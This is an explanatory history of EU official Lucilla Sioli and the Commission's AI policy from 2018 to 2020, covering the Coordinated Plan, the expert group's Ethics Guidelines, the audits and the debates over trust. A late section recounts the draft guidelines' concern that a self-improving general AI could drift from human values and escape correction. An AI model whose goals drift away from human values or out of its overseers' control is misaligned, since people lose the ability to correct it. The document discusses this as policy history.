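# Lucilla Sioli and the European Commission's early AI policy, 2018 to 2020

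## Sioli's post and the 2018 Coordinated Plan

Lucilla Sioli is an Italian economist and a career official of the European Commission, the European Union's executive body, which proposes EU laws. She was the Commission's director for artificial intelligence and digital industry when it wrote its first AI policies, between 2018 and 2020. The main texts of those years were the Coordinated Plan of December 2018, on joint action with national governments; the non-binding Ethics Guidelines of April 2019, drafted by outside experts; and the White Paper of February 2020, which proposed binding rules for high-risk uses of AI. The White Paper led to the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024.

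According to SXSW's *Lucilla Sioli*, a March 2019 speaker biography, she holds doctorates in economics from the University of Southampton and the Catholic University of Milan and has worked at the Commission since 1997. Before becoming a director, she headed the "Digital Economy and Skills" unit, which managed EU policy on digital skills and published the Digital Economy and Society Index, a comparison of how far member states have digitised.

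Her biographies don't date the promotion. Salzburg Global's *Lucilla Sioli* says she led digital skills policy from 2015 and calls her director for "digital industry", without mentioning AI. A European Internet Forum biography used the same short title but already listed AI policy among the directorate's tasks. AI seems to have become part of her job before it was added to her title. She had AI in her title by September 2018.

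Sioli now directs the EU AI Office, which the Commission set up in February 2024 and charged with enforcing the AI Act. The Washington think tank CSIS called her its director in *Inside Europe’s AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli* (2025), as did AI Week's conference page, *Lucilla Sioli*, in April 2026. Her duties have grown with the post. They include the whole European AI strategy, the implementation of the AI Act and international cooperation on AI, according to IHI's *Lucilla Sioli*, a biography from an EU health research partnership on whose board she sits.

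### How the Commission makes policy

The commissioners, one from each member state, lead the Commission politically. Permanent departments, called directorates-general, work under them. Sioli's department, DG CNECT (also written DG CONNECT), handles communications networks, content and technology. Such a department is divided into directorates, each containing several units with their own heads. A director has the units prepare drafts, negotiates with officials from national governments, meets companies and campaign groups, and explains the policy in public.

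A director cannot adopt a policy. A draft normally goes from the unit to the director, then to the director-general, and then to the commissioner's private office. Other departments comment on it along the way, sometimes extensively, and the commissioners adopt the final text as a body.

Roberto Viola was Sioli's director-general and appears under that title in The European Files' magazine issue *Artificial Intelligence, a digital, industrial and societal revolution* (2018). Until the Commission changed in 2019, Viola worked under Mariya Gabriel, the Commissioner for Digital Economy and Society, and Andrus Ansip, the vice-president for the Digital Single Market. From December 2019, political responsibility lay with Margrethe Vestager, the executive vice-president for digital policy, and Thierry Breton, the Commissioner for the Internal Market.

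The documents they adopted carry different levels of commitment. In a communication, the Commission announces what it intends to do and invites others to act, but the document has no legal force. The Coordinated Plan, an annex to a communication, recorded what the Commission and the governments had agreed to work on, and a government that did nothing faced no penalty. A white paper comes closer to legislation, since the Commission uses it to set out options for law and collect comments, but it is not a bill. Binding rules require a legislative proposal, which both the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, must adopt.

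The main dates are these:

- **10 April 2018:** The Commission launches a declaration of cooperation on AI, which all member states and Norway sign.
- **25 April 2018:** The Commission publishes its AI strategy, the communication *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*.
- **June 2018:** The Commission appoints the expert group, 52 outside experts. The European Council, made up of the heads of state or government, endorses the idea of a coordinated plan.
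- **7 December 2018:** The Commission publishes the Coordinated Plan.
- **8 April 2019:** The expert group's Ethics Guidelines appear.
- **1 December 2019:** A new Commission takes office under Ursula von der Leyen.
- **19 February 2020:** The Commission publishes the White Paper and opens a public consultation.
- **21 April 2021:** The Commission proposes the AI Act and issues a revised Coordinated Plan.

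### Sioli's share of the work

The SXSW biography states that "she is responsible" for policy development in AI, whereas the older European Internet Forum text, which is otherwise similar, gives that responsibility to the directorate she headed. This difference does not necessarily mean that her work had changed, but it is a reason not to take "responsible for" to mean that she wrote the policy herself.

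Martin Ulbrich, another economist, moved in 2018 to the DG CNECT unit that dealt with AI policy. The programme for EuroDIG's *Fighting COVID19 with AI* (2020), a session at a European conference on internet governance, describes his team as "in charge of the AI White Paper process". Since AI policy was a task of Sioli's directorate, the unit very probably reported to her, which would put the day-to-day work on the White Paper one level below her.

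Ulbrich also told the session why the Commission issued a White Paper. Its president had promised a regulation within the first 100 days, but this proved impossible because the subject was too complicated and needed wide consultation. The promise and its timetable came from several levels above Sioli. Ulbrich did not say who decided to consult before regulating.

Francesco Berlucchi makes the largest claim for Sioli in *AI Act, Europe and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, a profile for the Catholic University of Milan. He writes that she "led the work on the AI Act" under Breton's political guidance. The university is celebrating a former student, and the article opens with a newspaper's description of her as the most influential person in Europe on AI. But having an official lead the work while a commissioner gives political direction fits the way the Commission operates. The article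 also reports that Daniele Bellasio, deputy editor of the Italian business daily *Il Sole 24 Ore*, gave credit more widely, attributing the law to years of study by the "structure" that Sioli directed.

Sioli can reasonably be credited with running the part of DG CNECT that prepared AI policy and with answering to Viola and the commissioners for its work. Job descriptions don't show which ideas in the texts were hers, or what she argued publicly in her own words.

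### Why a plan, and what was in it

The Coordinated Plan fell within her remit. Between June and November 2018, the Commission worked it out with Norway, Switzerland and the Member States' Group on Digitising European Industry and AI, a group of national officials. Sioli coordinated the strategy for digitising industry, according to SXSW. But politicians spoke for the plan when it came out; the European Commission's press release, *Member States and Commission to work together to boost artificial intelligence* (2018), quotes Ansip and Gabriel.

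In the communication that introduced the plan, the European Commission began its case for joint action with Europe's low private investment in AI. It cited estimates by the consultancy McKinsey that this investment in 2016 was about €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe, €6.5–9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America. The Commission warned that without a major effort, Europe would lose skilled people and become a consumer of technology developed elsewhere.

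The European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) rests on the claim that Europe would have an impact only if governments and the Commission steered their investments in the same direction and drew in private money. More spending would not have been enough if 28 governments had each paid for their own research networks and test sites. There was also a technical reason to coordinate. Machine learning systems find patterns in data and generally do better with more of it, so pooling medical images from many countries could produce a better diagnostic tool than any one country's images. A company that meets different rules and standards at each border will also find it harder to grow.

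The plan had four areas: investment, data, talent and trust. For investment, the Commission wanted a new research partnership with industry, €100 million in 2020 for young companies working on AI and blockchain, and large shared sites where firms could test products in realistic conditions. It allocated up to €1.5 billion for those sites from Digital Europe, a proposed EU programme. For data, the plan included "data spaces", or shared pools of data for sectors such as manufacturing and energy, and a database of anonymised medical scans that patients would donate, at first for the common cancers. The talent measures included support for master's degrees and doctorates in AI and fuller use of the EU's work permit for skilled migrants. The trust area covered the expert group's work on ethics and a Commission review of whether existing safety and liability laws had gaps.

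The main target was €20 billion of public and private investment in total from 2018 to 2020, and then €20 billion every year. The Commission itself committed €1.5 billion for 2018–2020 from Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme. That was 70% more than in 2014–2017 but only 7.5% of the 2018–2020 target. The Commission wrote that the total would pass €20 billion "if Member States and the private sector make similar efforts".

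The later target depended even more on national governments and companies. The Commission expected €7 billion of the annual €20 billion to come from public budgets and proposed that the EU contribute at least €1 billion of that. National governments would then have to provide up to €6 billion a year, and companies about €13 billion.

The annual target also varied between documents. Gabriel, writing in The European Files in September 2018, called €20 billion the annual average for the following decade, and the December press release promised more than €20 billion per year over that decade. The plan itself called for investment to increase "progressively" to €20 billion a year during the decade. An average of €20 billion comes to €200 billion over ten years, while a steady increase from the 2018–2020 level that reaches €20 billion only in the tenth year comes to about €140 billion.

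National governments were supposed to fill in the missing detail. The Commission encouraged each of them to have an AI strategy with investment levels and concrete measures by mid-2019, but left the form and content to them. In December 2018 it counted five member states that had adopted a strategy with its own budget: France, Finland, Sweden, Germany and the United Kingdom, which was about to leave the EU. The Commission and the governments also promised to agree on common indicators during 2019 and to review the plan every year.

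### What the plan achieved

The next edition of the plan, published in 2021, kept the investment targets of 2018. In May 2024 the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, published special report 08/2024 on the EU's AI ambitions. The auditors judged the 2018 and 2021 plans comprehensive and broadly in line with good international practice, but were much more critical of their execution. They found that the Commission's coordination with member states had only "limited effects" because the Commission lacked the governance tools and information to do it well. It was unclear what each state would contribute to the investment targets, so there was no EU-wide overview. Four countries still had no AI strategy, five years after the 2018 plan had asked for one within months.

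The auditors also cited estimates that the gap in total AI investment between the United States and the EU more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, to over €10 billion. This is weak evidence against the plan, because most of its actions were only due to start in 2019 or 2020. The findings on governance are more informative, since they concern things the Commission had committed to doing itself.

The European Commission (2024) replied that the plan had evidently succeeded, because 23 member states had adopted national strategies, some of them late. That is a real increase from five, but the plan may not deserve all the credit. According to its own survey of December 2018, four states other than the United Kingdom already had a strategy and another twelve were writing one, so sixteen of today's 27 members had finished or begun before the plan was published. Some of them may have started because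 of the April declaration or the talks over the summer, in which case the wider effort at coordination deserves part of the credit. The count of 23 is not enough to tell these explanations apart, and it doesn't show whether the strategies were funded.

The two institutions also disagreed about EU spending. Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024) reports that the auditors found an underspend of €600 million, which they traced to the late start in 2021 of Horizon Europe, the successor research programme. The Commission answered that it had mobilised more than €3 billion for AI in 2021 and 2022, well above the promised €1 billion a year. Its figure refers to money offered in calls for grant proposals, which reaches projects later, so the two findings may be compatible.

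The Commission's defence is weaker on monitoring. Its in-house research service had used a project named AI Watch to follow the adoption of national strategies from the beginning. But the Commission only started to develop a new framework for tracking public and private investment in 2023, four years after the date for agreeing common indicators.

In October 2024, Agence Europe's *EU Council wants more investment in AI* described a draft in which the member states largely endorsed the auditors' recommendations. They wrote that the 2018 investment targets "can no longer serve as a benchmark" and called for a revised plan. The Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' Special Report No 08/2024* (2024) records that finance ministers approved the final text on 5 November. National governments had themselves controlled far more of the money needed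 to meet those targets than the Commission had.

Mihails Kozlovs, who led the audit, wrote in the ECA Journal (2026) that its results were still "highly relevant". Only nine of the 20 states that answered the auditors' survey had specific budgets for their AI strategies. In the others, AI funding was spread across ministries and sector programmes, which made national spending impossible to track. Kozlovs described the result as 27 separate AI ecosystems, a few well developed and many at a very early stage, which is close to the fragmentation the plan was meant to fix.

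Kozlovs saw the same weakness in InvestAI, a programme the Commission launched in 2025 to mobilise €200 billion by 2030. The EU itself is to supply €20 billion, a tenth of the total and a larger share than in 2018. The rest depends on governments and companies whose contributions remain unclear. Kozlovs conceded that with an EU budget of this size "there is no other way" than to rely on the member states, so the larger fault is the failure to specify who will pay, how much and when. He thought the AI Office, which Sioli now directs, could help with this, but doubted that an administrative unit inside a large public organisation would have the necessary powers or agility.

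## Sioli's public case: trust first, law only where risk is high

On 21 September 2018, the day after the expert group's first workshop, Sioli reported on it to the European AI Alliance, an online forum where the Commission collected views on AI. In her blog post, *First workshop of the High-Level Expert Group on AI*, she wrote that the forum's members had sent 40 replies on five topics, including "trusted AI" and transparency and accountability. She agreed with many of their ideas and thought that developing and implementing them would still take a lot of work.

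One suggestion was a European AI certification chain, which Sioli called "worth exploring". Certification, in which an assessor checks a product against agreed requirements, can be voluntary or a legal condition of sale, and she didn't say which she had in mind. But Viola had told members of the European Parliament in May 2018 that the department planned no AI laws before the Commission's term ended in autumn 2019, according to Agence Europe's *Roberto Viola defends Commission's strategy on artificial intelligence to MEPs*.

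In March 2019, Sioli spoke about AI ethics at South by Southwest (SXSW), a technology and culture festival in Austin, Texas. The EU presented the session, which was to cover the coming Ethics Guidelines and their enforcement, according to the description in SXSW's *Algorithms Go to Law School*. Lahey's *Regulating AI*, a blog post for the software company Zendesk, lists Sioli on the panel with Francesca Rossi of IBM, Tess Posner of the education charity AI4All and Lynne Parker of the White House science office.

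Lahey came away thinking regulation was a long way off. The panellists discussed transparency and human dignity but named few specific laws, and one listener complained that AI was no longer an infant but a badly behaved teenager. Parker expected standards to spread once the big companies adopted them. Lahey reports that the EU, by contrast, was not relying on the market to ensure good behaviour, though Sioli gave no concrete examples of rules. She called for international cooperation so that Europeans could "trust the AI that comes from other parts of the world".

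That remark points to a weakness in any scheme that covers only European developers. If Europeans use a lot of American or Chinese software, promises by European companies can have only a limited effect on their trust in AI. The AI Act later addressed this by binding anyone who sells an AI system in the EU, wherever the company is based.

### The argument in the Dutch interview

Sioli made her fullest case in *EU en AI*, an interview in Dutch for a magazine of the IT services company Atos. The trade publication Computable also ran the interview. It probably took place between 25 November 2020 and April 2021, since the introduction mentions a Commission proposal of 25 November and Sioli still spoke of AI legislation as something to come.

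She began with the economy, saying that Europe could lead the world in AI by investing in industrial applications. It had a comparative advantage in cars and medical equipment, and a strong position in energy distribution and financial services. Companies could extend this advantage by sharing more industrial data, which they still rarely did across sectors and borders.

Sioli thought people's worries about AI and data were mostly about fundamental rights and safety. Citizens expect AI not to discriminate against them when they deal with public authorities or employers, and to be safe in medical equipment. She thought Europe needed AI all the same, partly because it would make public administration more efficient, but "innovation only works on the basis of trust," she said (translated from the Dutch). The Commission therefore had to encourage innovation and increase trust at the same time.

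Sioli described legislation as a last resort. "Regulation is always something you do when you really can't manage anything else," she said (also in translation), adding that the Commission would apply the principle of proportionality, a rule of EU law that the EU may not go further than its aim requires. For AI, she explained, this meant new legislation for higher-risk applications. Her example was a safety assessment for robots, to check that the AI in them works and is used as intended. The assessment would make harm less likely, though it would not rule out every risk.

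The robot is an easier case than the discrimination she had mentioned earlier. Engineers can test whether a machine stops when someone steps in front of it, but before they can test recruitment software for discrimination, someone has to decide what fair selection is. In Cornell Keynotes' *AI in the EU*, an interview from 2025 or later, Lutz Finger asked Sioli whether a trustworthy system would pick equal numbers of men and women, match their shares in the profession or choose the best candidates. She answered that it would ignore gender and go by the abilities shown in people's CVs.

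Ignoring gender may not be enough, however, because software can discriminate without considering it directly. Lahey had described an Amazon recruitment system that favoured applicants who used the words "capture" and "execute", which men used far more often. Sioli gave a better answer to this problem when she also told Finger that companies must check such a system for bias before they sell it and document how they built it.

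Others at the Commission were making much the same argument before the interview. FERMA's *The Ethics Guidelines*, a report by a federation of risk managers on a June 2019 conference, describes the Commission as intending to be cautious with regulation and to apply proportionality. The European Commission's *Second European AI Alliance Assembly* (2020) reports that, at an online conference in October 2020, Breton said citizens needed trust to use AI without scepticism, and Viola said there could be no excellence in AI if people did not trust it. The interview is good evidence that Sioli was prepared to defend this argument in public, but not that it began with her.

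### What she said in 2021 and 2025

Labbate (2021), in *More funding and research*, reported on a panel held by the news site EURACTIV shortly before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Sioli described the Commission's approach as "positive but careful". She said that AI excited some people while others saw it as a nightmare that threatened freedom, and that the Commission favoured neither side. Asked whether the Commission could trust Big Tech, she insisted on transparency. In Labbate's paraphrase, she also wanted one system of rules for everyone, with no special focus on the largest companies.

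Applying the same rules to large and small companies makes sense if the rules are meant to prevent harm, since a biased recruitment tool does the same damage whoever sells it. But a small company has less revenue to pay for the same checks. Sioli's slides from 23 April 2021, two days after the proposal, included support for small firms and "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can test products under a regulator's supervision.

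She showed those slides at *A European approach to the regulation of artificial intelligence*, a webinar hosted by CEPS, a Brussels think tank. In *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Sioli (2021) listed mistrust as one reason to regulate, along with safety, fundamental rights, legal uncertainty and market fragmentation. High-risk systems would need the CE mark, which indicates that a product complies with EU rules, and their makers would first have to assess and document compliance. This resembles the certification she had thought worth exploring in 2018, but that doesn't prove that the idea came from the forum. Most other systems would have no new obligations or only a duty to be open with users.

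A week later, Sioli and Viola (2021) made the economic argument most explicitly in *Here lies the true strength of our AI Regulation*. They wrote that the rules would help build trust in digital technologies "and therefore greater demand", and that start-ups that followed them would gain an advantage over international competitors. The rules would cover less than 10% of current AI applications. Since Sioli wrote the article with her director-general, its views can't be credited to her alone.

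Sioli was still defending this position in August 2025, when she spoke to CSIS as director of the AI Office. She described innovation policy and trust policy as "two sides of the same coin", much as the German state secretary Ulrich Nußbaum had said of innovation and trust at the October 2020 conference. She saw no trade-off between innovation and regulation, and estimated that the AI Act left 90% of the AI market unregulated. She also defended the law on grounds unrelated to trust, saying that the alternative might have been 27 national AI acts.

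Her emphasis had changed, though. In the Dutch interview she had described regulation as a last resort, but in 2025 she called the AI rules "an integral component of our innovation policy". Her job may explain much of the difference, because by then she was responsible for applying a law the EU had already adopted.

### Risks she did not raise

Between 2018 and 2021, Sioli talked about discrimination, unsafe products, privacy and opaque systems. She did not mention loss of control, the danger that people could no longer correct or stop a very capable AI system. Her 2021 slides listed "autonomy" and "unpredictability" among the reasons to regulate and human oversight among the requirements, but she applied these to particular uses such as recruitment and medical devices. At CSIS she mentioned the AI Act's extra obligations for the most advanced models and the possible "biological or nuclear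 impacts" of a model, but again did not mention loss of control.

This doesn't mean she dismissed the danger, since her directorate and many of her engagements dealt with industry. At a European Commission event in Madrid in November 2019, for example, she introduced a panel on what AI could offer industry. Atos asked her mainly about data and industrial cooperation, and CSIS about investment, regulation and relations with the United States. She had at least come across broader fears, since she was listed as a speaker at a private Science|Business roundtable whose invitation mentioned the fear of AI "empowering machines to run society".

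### Can law be a last resort if trust is essential?

Sioli described law as a last resort. In the Dutch interview she did so immediately after saying that policy, regulation and standards had to create the conditions for innovation. But if innovation depends on trust, and trust depends on law, law should come early.

These statements are compatible if trust is the goal and law is only one way to reach it. Companies can also earn trust with good products, voluntary codes or certification, and Europe already had laws on discrimination and product safety. On this view, new legislation is justified where these have fallen short. But Sioli didn't argue in the interview that they had fallen short for high-risk AI, and some in industry denied that they had. At the October 2020 conference, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl of the trade association DigitalEurope said the sector already had a very good system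 of self-regulation.

Trust is harder to reconcile with proportionality. Proportionality limits new rules to the uses most likely to cause serious harm, but trust depends on what people fear, which may include uses the Commission considers low-risk. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC told the conference that people feared manipulation and systems that the authorities could not control. Her examples of possible harm included algorithmic recommendations in digital advertising and prices tailored to each customer.

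The organisers also asked the online audience whether regulation should be limited to high-risk systems, and most voters said no. The vote is only weak evidence that the European Commission's approach would leave people unsatisfied, because the Commission gave no vote counts in its report and people who choose to attend a conference on AI policy aren't representative of the public.

Sioli could reply that rules for harmless uses would raise costs without making anyone safer. That is a good defence of proportionality, but it is about preventing harm rather than building trust. The trust argument works only if people either already trust the 90% of the market that the law leaves alone, or come to trust it more because medical devices and recruitment software face strict rules. Either is possible, but Sioli argued for neither in the interview or at CSIS.

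### Do rules create trust, and does trust create demand?

Rules may fail to create trust if people haven't heard of them or don't expect anyone to enforce them. And greater trust may not raise demand much if companies mainly lack skills, data or money.

Even critics of heavy regulation accepted that trust affects demand. At a December 2020 event recorded in the Center for Data Innovation's *European AI Policy Conference*, Jérôme Pesenti of Facebook said a lack of trust could hold back AI adoption. Tabitha Goldstaub, who chaired the UK government's AI Council, called public confidence a paramount driver of adoption.

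They agreed less on whether law was the right way to build trust. Dita Charanzová, a vice-president of the European Parliament, warned that compulsory assessments would cause delays and costs, and wanted them to be the exception. Magdalena Piech of the European Tech Alliance, an industry group, thought companies would win trust by using AI to improve safety and daily life. Both had a stake in the outcome, as did Sioli and Viola.

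More recent contributions have mostly restated the argument. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper, presents consumer trust and legal certainty as benefits of regulation. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner now responsible for technology, still maintained in autumn 2026 that the right kind of regulation builds the trust on which innovation depends. In the University of Amsterdam's *There is a mismatch between what governments decide on AI regulation* (2025), the researcher Sophie Morosoli discusses the tension between what citizens want and governments' recent moves to ease the rules. But public support for regulation is not evidence that regulation increases use, because people may want strict rules for a technology whether they intend to avoid it or already use it every day.

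Surveys can't easily settle the question either, because even if people who trust AI use it more, good experiences with AI may have led them to trust it. A better test would compare the adoption of similar products before and after the rules took effect, or in places with and without them. When Sioli spoke to CSIS, this was not yet possible for high-risk systems because their obligations were not due to apply until August 2026. The Commission was also considering whether to propose a delay.

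As evidence, Sioli told CSIS that more than 76 groups had expressed interest in building "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models, and that the EU's existing public supercomputers for AI were already full. This suggests that the AI Act had not frightened off investors. But expressing interest did not commit the groups to building anything, governments would pay part of the cost, and demand for computing power has little to do with whether the public trusts AI.

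Sioli attributed Europe's delay in AI mainly to fragmented markets, and also to weaker links between companies and a lack of large platforms with their own data and cloud computing. She didn't blame mistrust, but this is consistent with her argument about trust, since those problems mostly affect the development of AI, while trust matters more for its use. However, speakers at the October 2020 conference described other obstacles to its use, including poor skills and the difficulty of getting research into small companies, so trust is probably one of several constraints.

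The importance of trust also depends on who chooses the system. A patient who distrusts an AI diagnosis can often ask for another opinion, so trust may well affect demand in medicine. In recruitment, the employer buys the software, and an applicant who distrusts it may have no alternative but to give up on the job. Universities also choose their own admissions software. Sioli told Cornell Keynotes that some such systems in the EU had judged applicants by the school they had attended, which put students from poorer areas at a disadvantage. Those students' distrust would have done little to reduce sales of the software. For uses like these, the case for binding rules rests on the fundamental rights that Sioli also invoked, and would hold even if trust had no effect on adoption.

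## Whether voluntary ethics guidelines were enough

The Commission first tried to build trust in AI without a new law. In June 2018 it asked the expert group to write ethics guidelines for anyone who develops or uses AI, and to recommend policies and investments to the EU institutions and national governments. The experts set up a working group for each task.

### The expert group

DG CNECT selected the 52 members through an open call, according to Köszegi, a member and professor of labour science in Vienna. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP, chaired the group. Smuha (2019), a lawyer who coordinated the group at DG CNECT, gives an insider's account in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The members came from 28 countries, and 44% were women. In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta counted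 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google and Airbus. Trade associations brought industry's total to 26 seats, half of the group. Consumer and civil rights organisations had ten seats, and four members were experts in ethics.

Sioli reported on the group's first workshop to the European AI Alliance, a forum anyone could join. The Alliance had more than 2,700 members by April 2019, according to *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the communication in which the European Commission welcomed the Guidelines.

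The experts published a draft on 18 December 2018 and received more than 500 comments in six weeks. Readers complained that the draft mixed up law and ethics, so a small team of members went through the text to separate them. In response to the comments, the experts also added advice on what to do when two principles conflict and widened the scope from AI "made in Europe" to any AI used there. The wider scope fits what Sioli said at SXSW that March about trusting AI from elsewhere.

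The Commission chose the members of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, defined their tasks, set a nine-month deadline and provided the staff, but it did not control the text. A notice in the group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) gives the experts sole responsibility for the contents and describes the Commission's staff as having "facilitated" the work. The secretariat probably belonged to Sioli's directorate, but that would not make her an author of the Guidelines.

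The Commission still had considerable power because it defined the expert group's task. It had asked for voluntary guidelines, and since expert groups can't make binding rules, the 52 members could not have done so even if they had all wanted to.

### What the Guidelines contain

The experts define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. They include robustness because a well-meant system can still do harm if it fails. They derive four principles from fundamental rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Explicability means that people can find out how a system works and why it reached a decision.

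From these principles the experts derived seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions and step in when necessary
- technical robustness and safety: the system resists attacks and has a fallback if something fails
- privacy and data governance: developers protect personal data and check the quality of what they use
- transparency: people know when they are dealing with AI and can get an explanation of its decisions
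- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: developers avoid unfair bias and make the system usable for people with disabilities
- societal and environmental well-being: developers consider the effects on society, democracy and nature
- accountability: auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can seek redress

The December draft had ten requirements. The experts combined eight of them in pairs, kept transparency and accountability, and added one on society and the environment. They also dropped a fifth principle, beneficence, or doing good, which Smuha counts among the most disputed points.

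The third chapter of the Guidelines contains an assessment list, with questions under each requirement for developers and users of AI to answer about their own systems. For example, a company might make software that ranks job applications and train it on employers' past decisions. Under non-discrimination and fairness, the company has to say which definition of fairness it uses, whether it considered others and how it measures the result. Other questions cover how well the data represent the people the system will assess and whether outsiders can report bias. The experts did not supply a definition of fairness, so the company must answer for itself the question that Finger later put to Sioli. If it decides that equally qualified men and women should have the same chance of reaching the shortlist, but its tests show that women's chances are lower, it should correct the data or the model and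 test again.

For transparency, the company has to consider whether it can explain a ranking to the applicant and whether applicants know that software is used to assess them. Replacing a system that is too complex to explain with a simpler one might reduce accuracy. The experts advise developers to weigh such trade-offs and document their decisions. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the company should not go ahead with the system "in that form".

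But the company assesses its own answers. The Guidelines have no pass mark, outside inspection or penalty, so the company could give bad answers to both sets of questions and still sell the software. A rejected applicant could still sue under existing discrimination or data protection laws, but would probably never see the test results.

### The case for starting with guidance

Many governments and organisations had already published principles for AI by 2019. Smuha argues that developers needed practical steps for applying them, and that trying steps out was the way to find good ones. Under this approach, which she calls "regulatory humility", the Commission could test the assessment list on real systems, in companies of different sizes and sectors, and use the results when it came to legislate.

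She also denies that the Guidelines were a substitute for law. EU laws already applied to AI, and the Commission was reviewing several of them for gaps. The experts wrote in the Guidelines that they did not mean to replace or deter regulation, and they were preparing recommendations on new rules at the same time. Smuha thinks the complaint that the Guidelines had no legal force is "misplaced", because the group had done what the Commission asked.

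That clears the experts of blame, but not the Commission. Smuha adds that nobody had declared a moratorium on new regulation, but this is true only in a formal sense. On 16 May 2018, about six weeks before the group first met, Viola said that his department planned no AI law in that Commission's term, as Agence Europe reported. The experts therefore knew, or could have known, when they began work that no AI law would come for more than a year. Viola's statement doesn't show that he opposed such a law in principle, since a Commission with about a year and a half left might not have got one through Parliament and the Council.

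Industry liked the idea of a trial. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who jointly led the drafting of the assessment list, welcomed it in *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), a statement by DIGITALEUROPE, the trade association she headed. She argued that policymakers could learn and avoid "unforeseen consequences" only by testing the proposal in practice. This was reasonable, since a large bank may be able to answer a question from records it already keeps, while a company with ten employees may need weeks. But companies joined the trial by choice, and those with problems to hide had less reason to take part.

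### Red lines and "ethics washing"

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, signed the Guidelines as a member of the group and attacked them in a newspaper as soon as they came out. In extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he calls them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best in the world on the subject.

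Metzinger's main complaint was about red lines, meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. He told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, of the online retailer Zalando, had the job of drafting them. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, automatically identifying people by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal that they are AI. Industry members then pressed the group to delete the term "red lines", he said. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, also a member, said Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

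At least some of the softening came before the public consultation. The December draft already lists these uses as "critical concerns", and in it the experts admit that they could not agree on how much of a concern each one was.

Metzinger went too far when he concluded that the final text contained no non-negotiable principles, because the experts describe some rights in it, such as human dignity, as absolute and not open to trade-offs. But he was right about the practical effect. Anyone can tell when a government has broken a ban on scoring citizens, but if the rule is only that AI must respect dignity, the government that wants to score its citizens gets to decide whether scoring is compatible with dignity.

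Metzinger's broader charge was "ethics washing". He told university leaders that companies cultivate ethical debates "in order to delay, postpone, avoid" regulation, according to Times Higher Education. A long debate gives the impression that someone is dealing with the problem, so legislators wait. Klöver and Fanta report one actual delay, in November 2018, when the group stopped discussing laws because it feared it would not finish the Guidelines on time. The Commission's tight deadline explains this delay as well as an industry plan would, and the group still delivered its recommendations in June 2019.

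Pachl thought the group "too industry-dominated". She pointed out that SAP had links to the group through its own expert, its trade association and the chairman. Smuha answers that the group worked by consensus, so no faction could impose its views, and that any member could have written a dissenting opinion, though none did. But consensus protects better against unwelcome additions than against deletions. A determined minority can hold up a whole document over one passage, and the easiest way to satisfy that minority is to cut the passage. The rules allowed a vote if consensus failed, but a split vote would have damaged guidelines that companies were free to ignore.

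Metzinger also called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", since only people can be trustworthy. The experts had explained in the final text that the term covers the people and organisations behind a system as well as the machine. His next point was that a dishonest company with good, robust AI would become better at behaving badly. The experts had less of an answer to this, because voluntary guidelines do little about a company that doesn't want to follow them.

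In a 2021 interview with the German magazine Forschung & Lehre, Metzinger called the basic idea of the European approach exactly right and said that ethically trustworthy technology could give Europe an edge where it had fallen behind the United States and China. Sioli and Viola had made much the same commercial argument a few months earlier. Metzinger and Smuha agreed that ethics could not replace law, but disagreed about whether the Guidelines would hasten or delay binding rules.

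### The dispute over artificial general intelligence

One of the cuts Metzinger most regretted, which had little to do with industry, was the December draft's subsection on longer-term concerns. Its three examples were artificial consciousness, meaning systems that may have experiences of their own; artificial moral agents, which would form moral judgments and act on them; and artificial general intelligence (AGI) that improves itself without supervision. AGI is AI that could learn any intellectual task a human can. The experts warned in a footnote that even if designers carefully built human values into such a system, it might lose its alignment with them because its goals might change as it improved itself. They thought the probability might be very low but the harm very high, and wanted Europe to invest in reducing the uncertainty.

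A short paragraph in the final Guidelines calls for regular assessment of long-term concerns, with a footnote that gives examples and says many consider them unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta exaggerate slightly when they write that the section "disappeared completely". They report that the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi had threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in. Smuha recalls that the members argued about AGI until the last hour of their last meeting, and that members of the same interest group often disagreed about it. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019), a Swedish mathematician who had worked with Metzinger on proposed passages that the group did not use, shared his disappointment.

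The draft's case for devoting a few resources to an unlikely but very serious danger did not depend on AGI being close. The sceptics could fairly say that all AI in 2019 was built for particular tasks, and that talk of conscious machines might distract from recruitment and policing software already in use. Developers have since built general-purpose models, and the EU's legislators returned to the subject in the AI Act. Its preamble lists control and alignment problems among the possible risks of the most capable models.

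### From guidance to law

In April 2019, the Commission supported the seven requirements, encouraged companies to apply them and said it would "propose any next steps" after a review in early 2020. Agence Europe's *Ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* described the period before the review as a year to see whether companies followed the principles or the Commission had to regulate. New law was now a possible outcome, which was a change from Viola's statement eleven months earlier.

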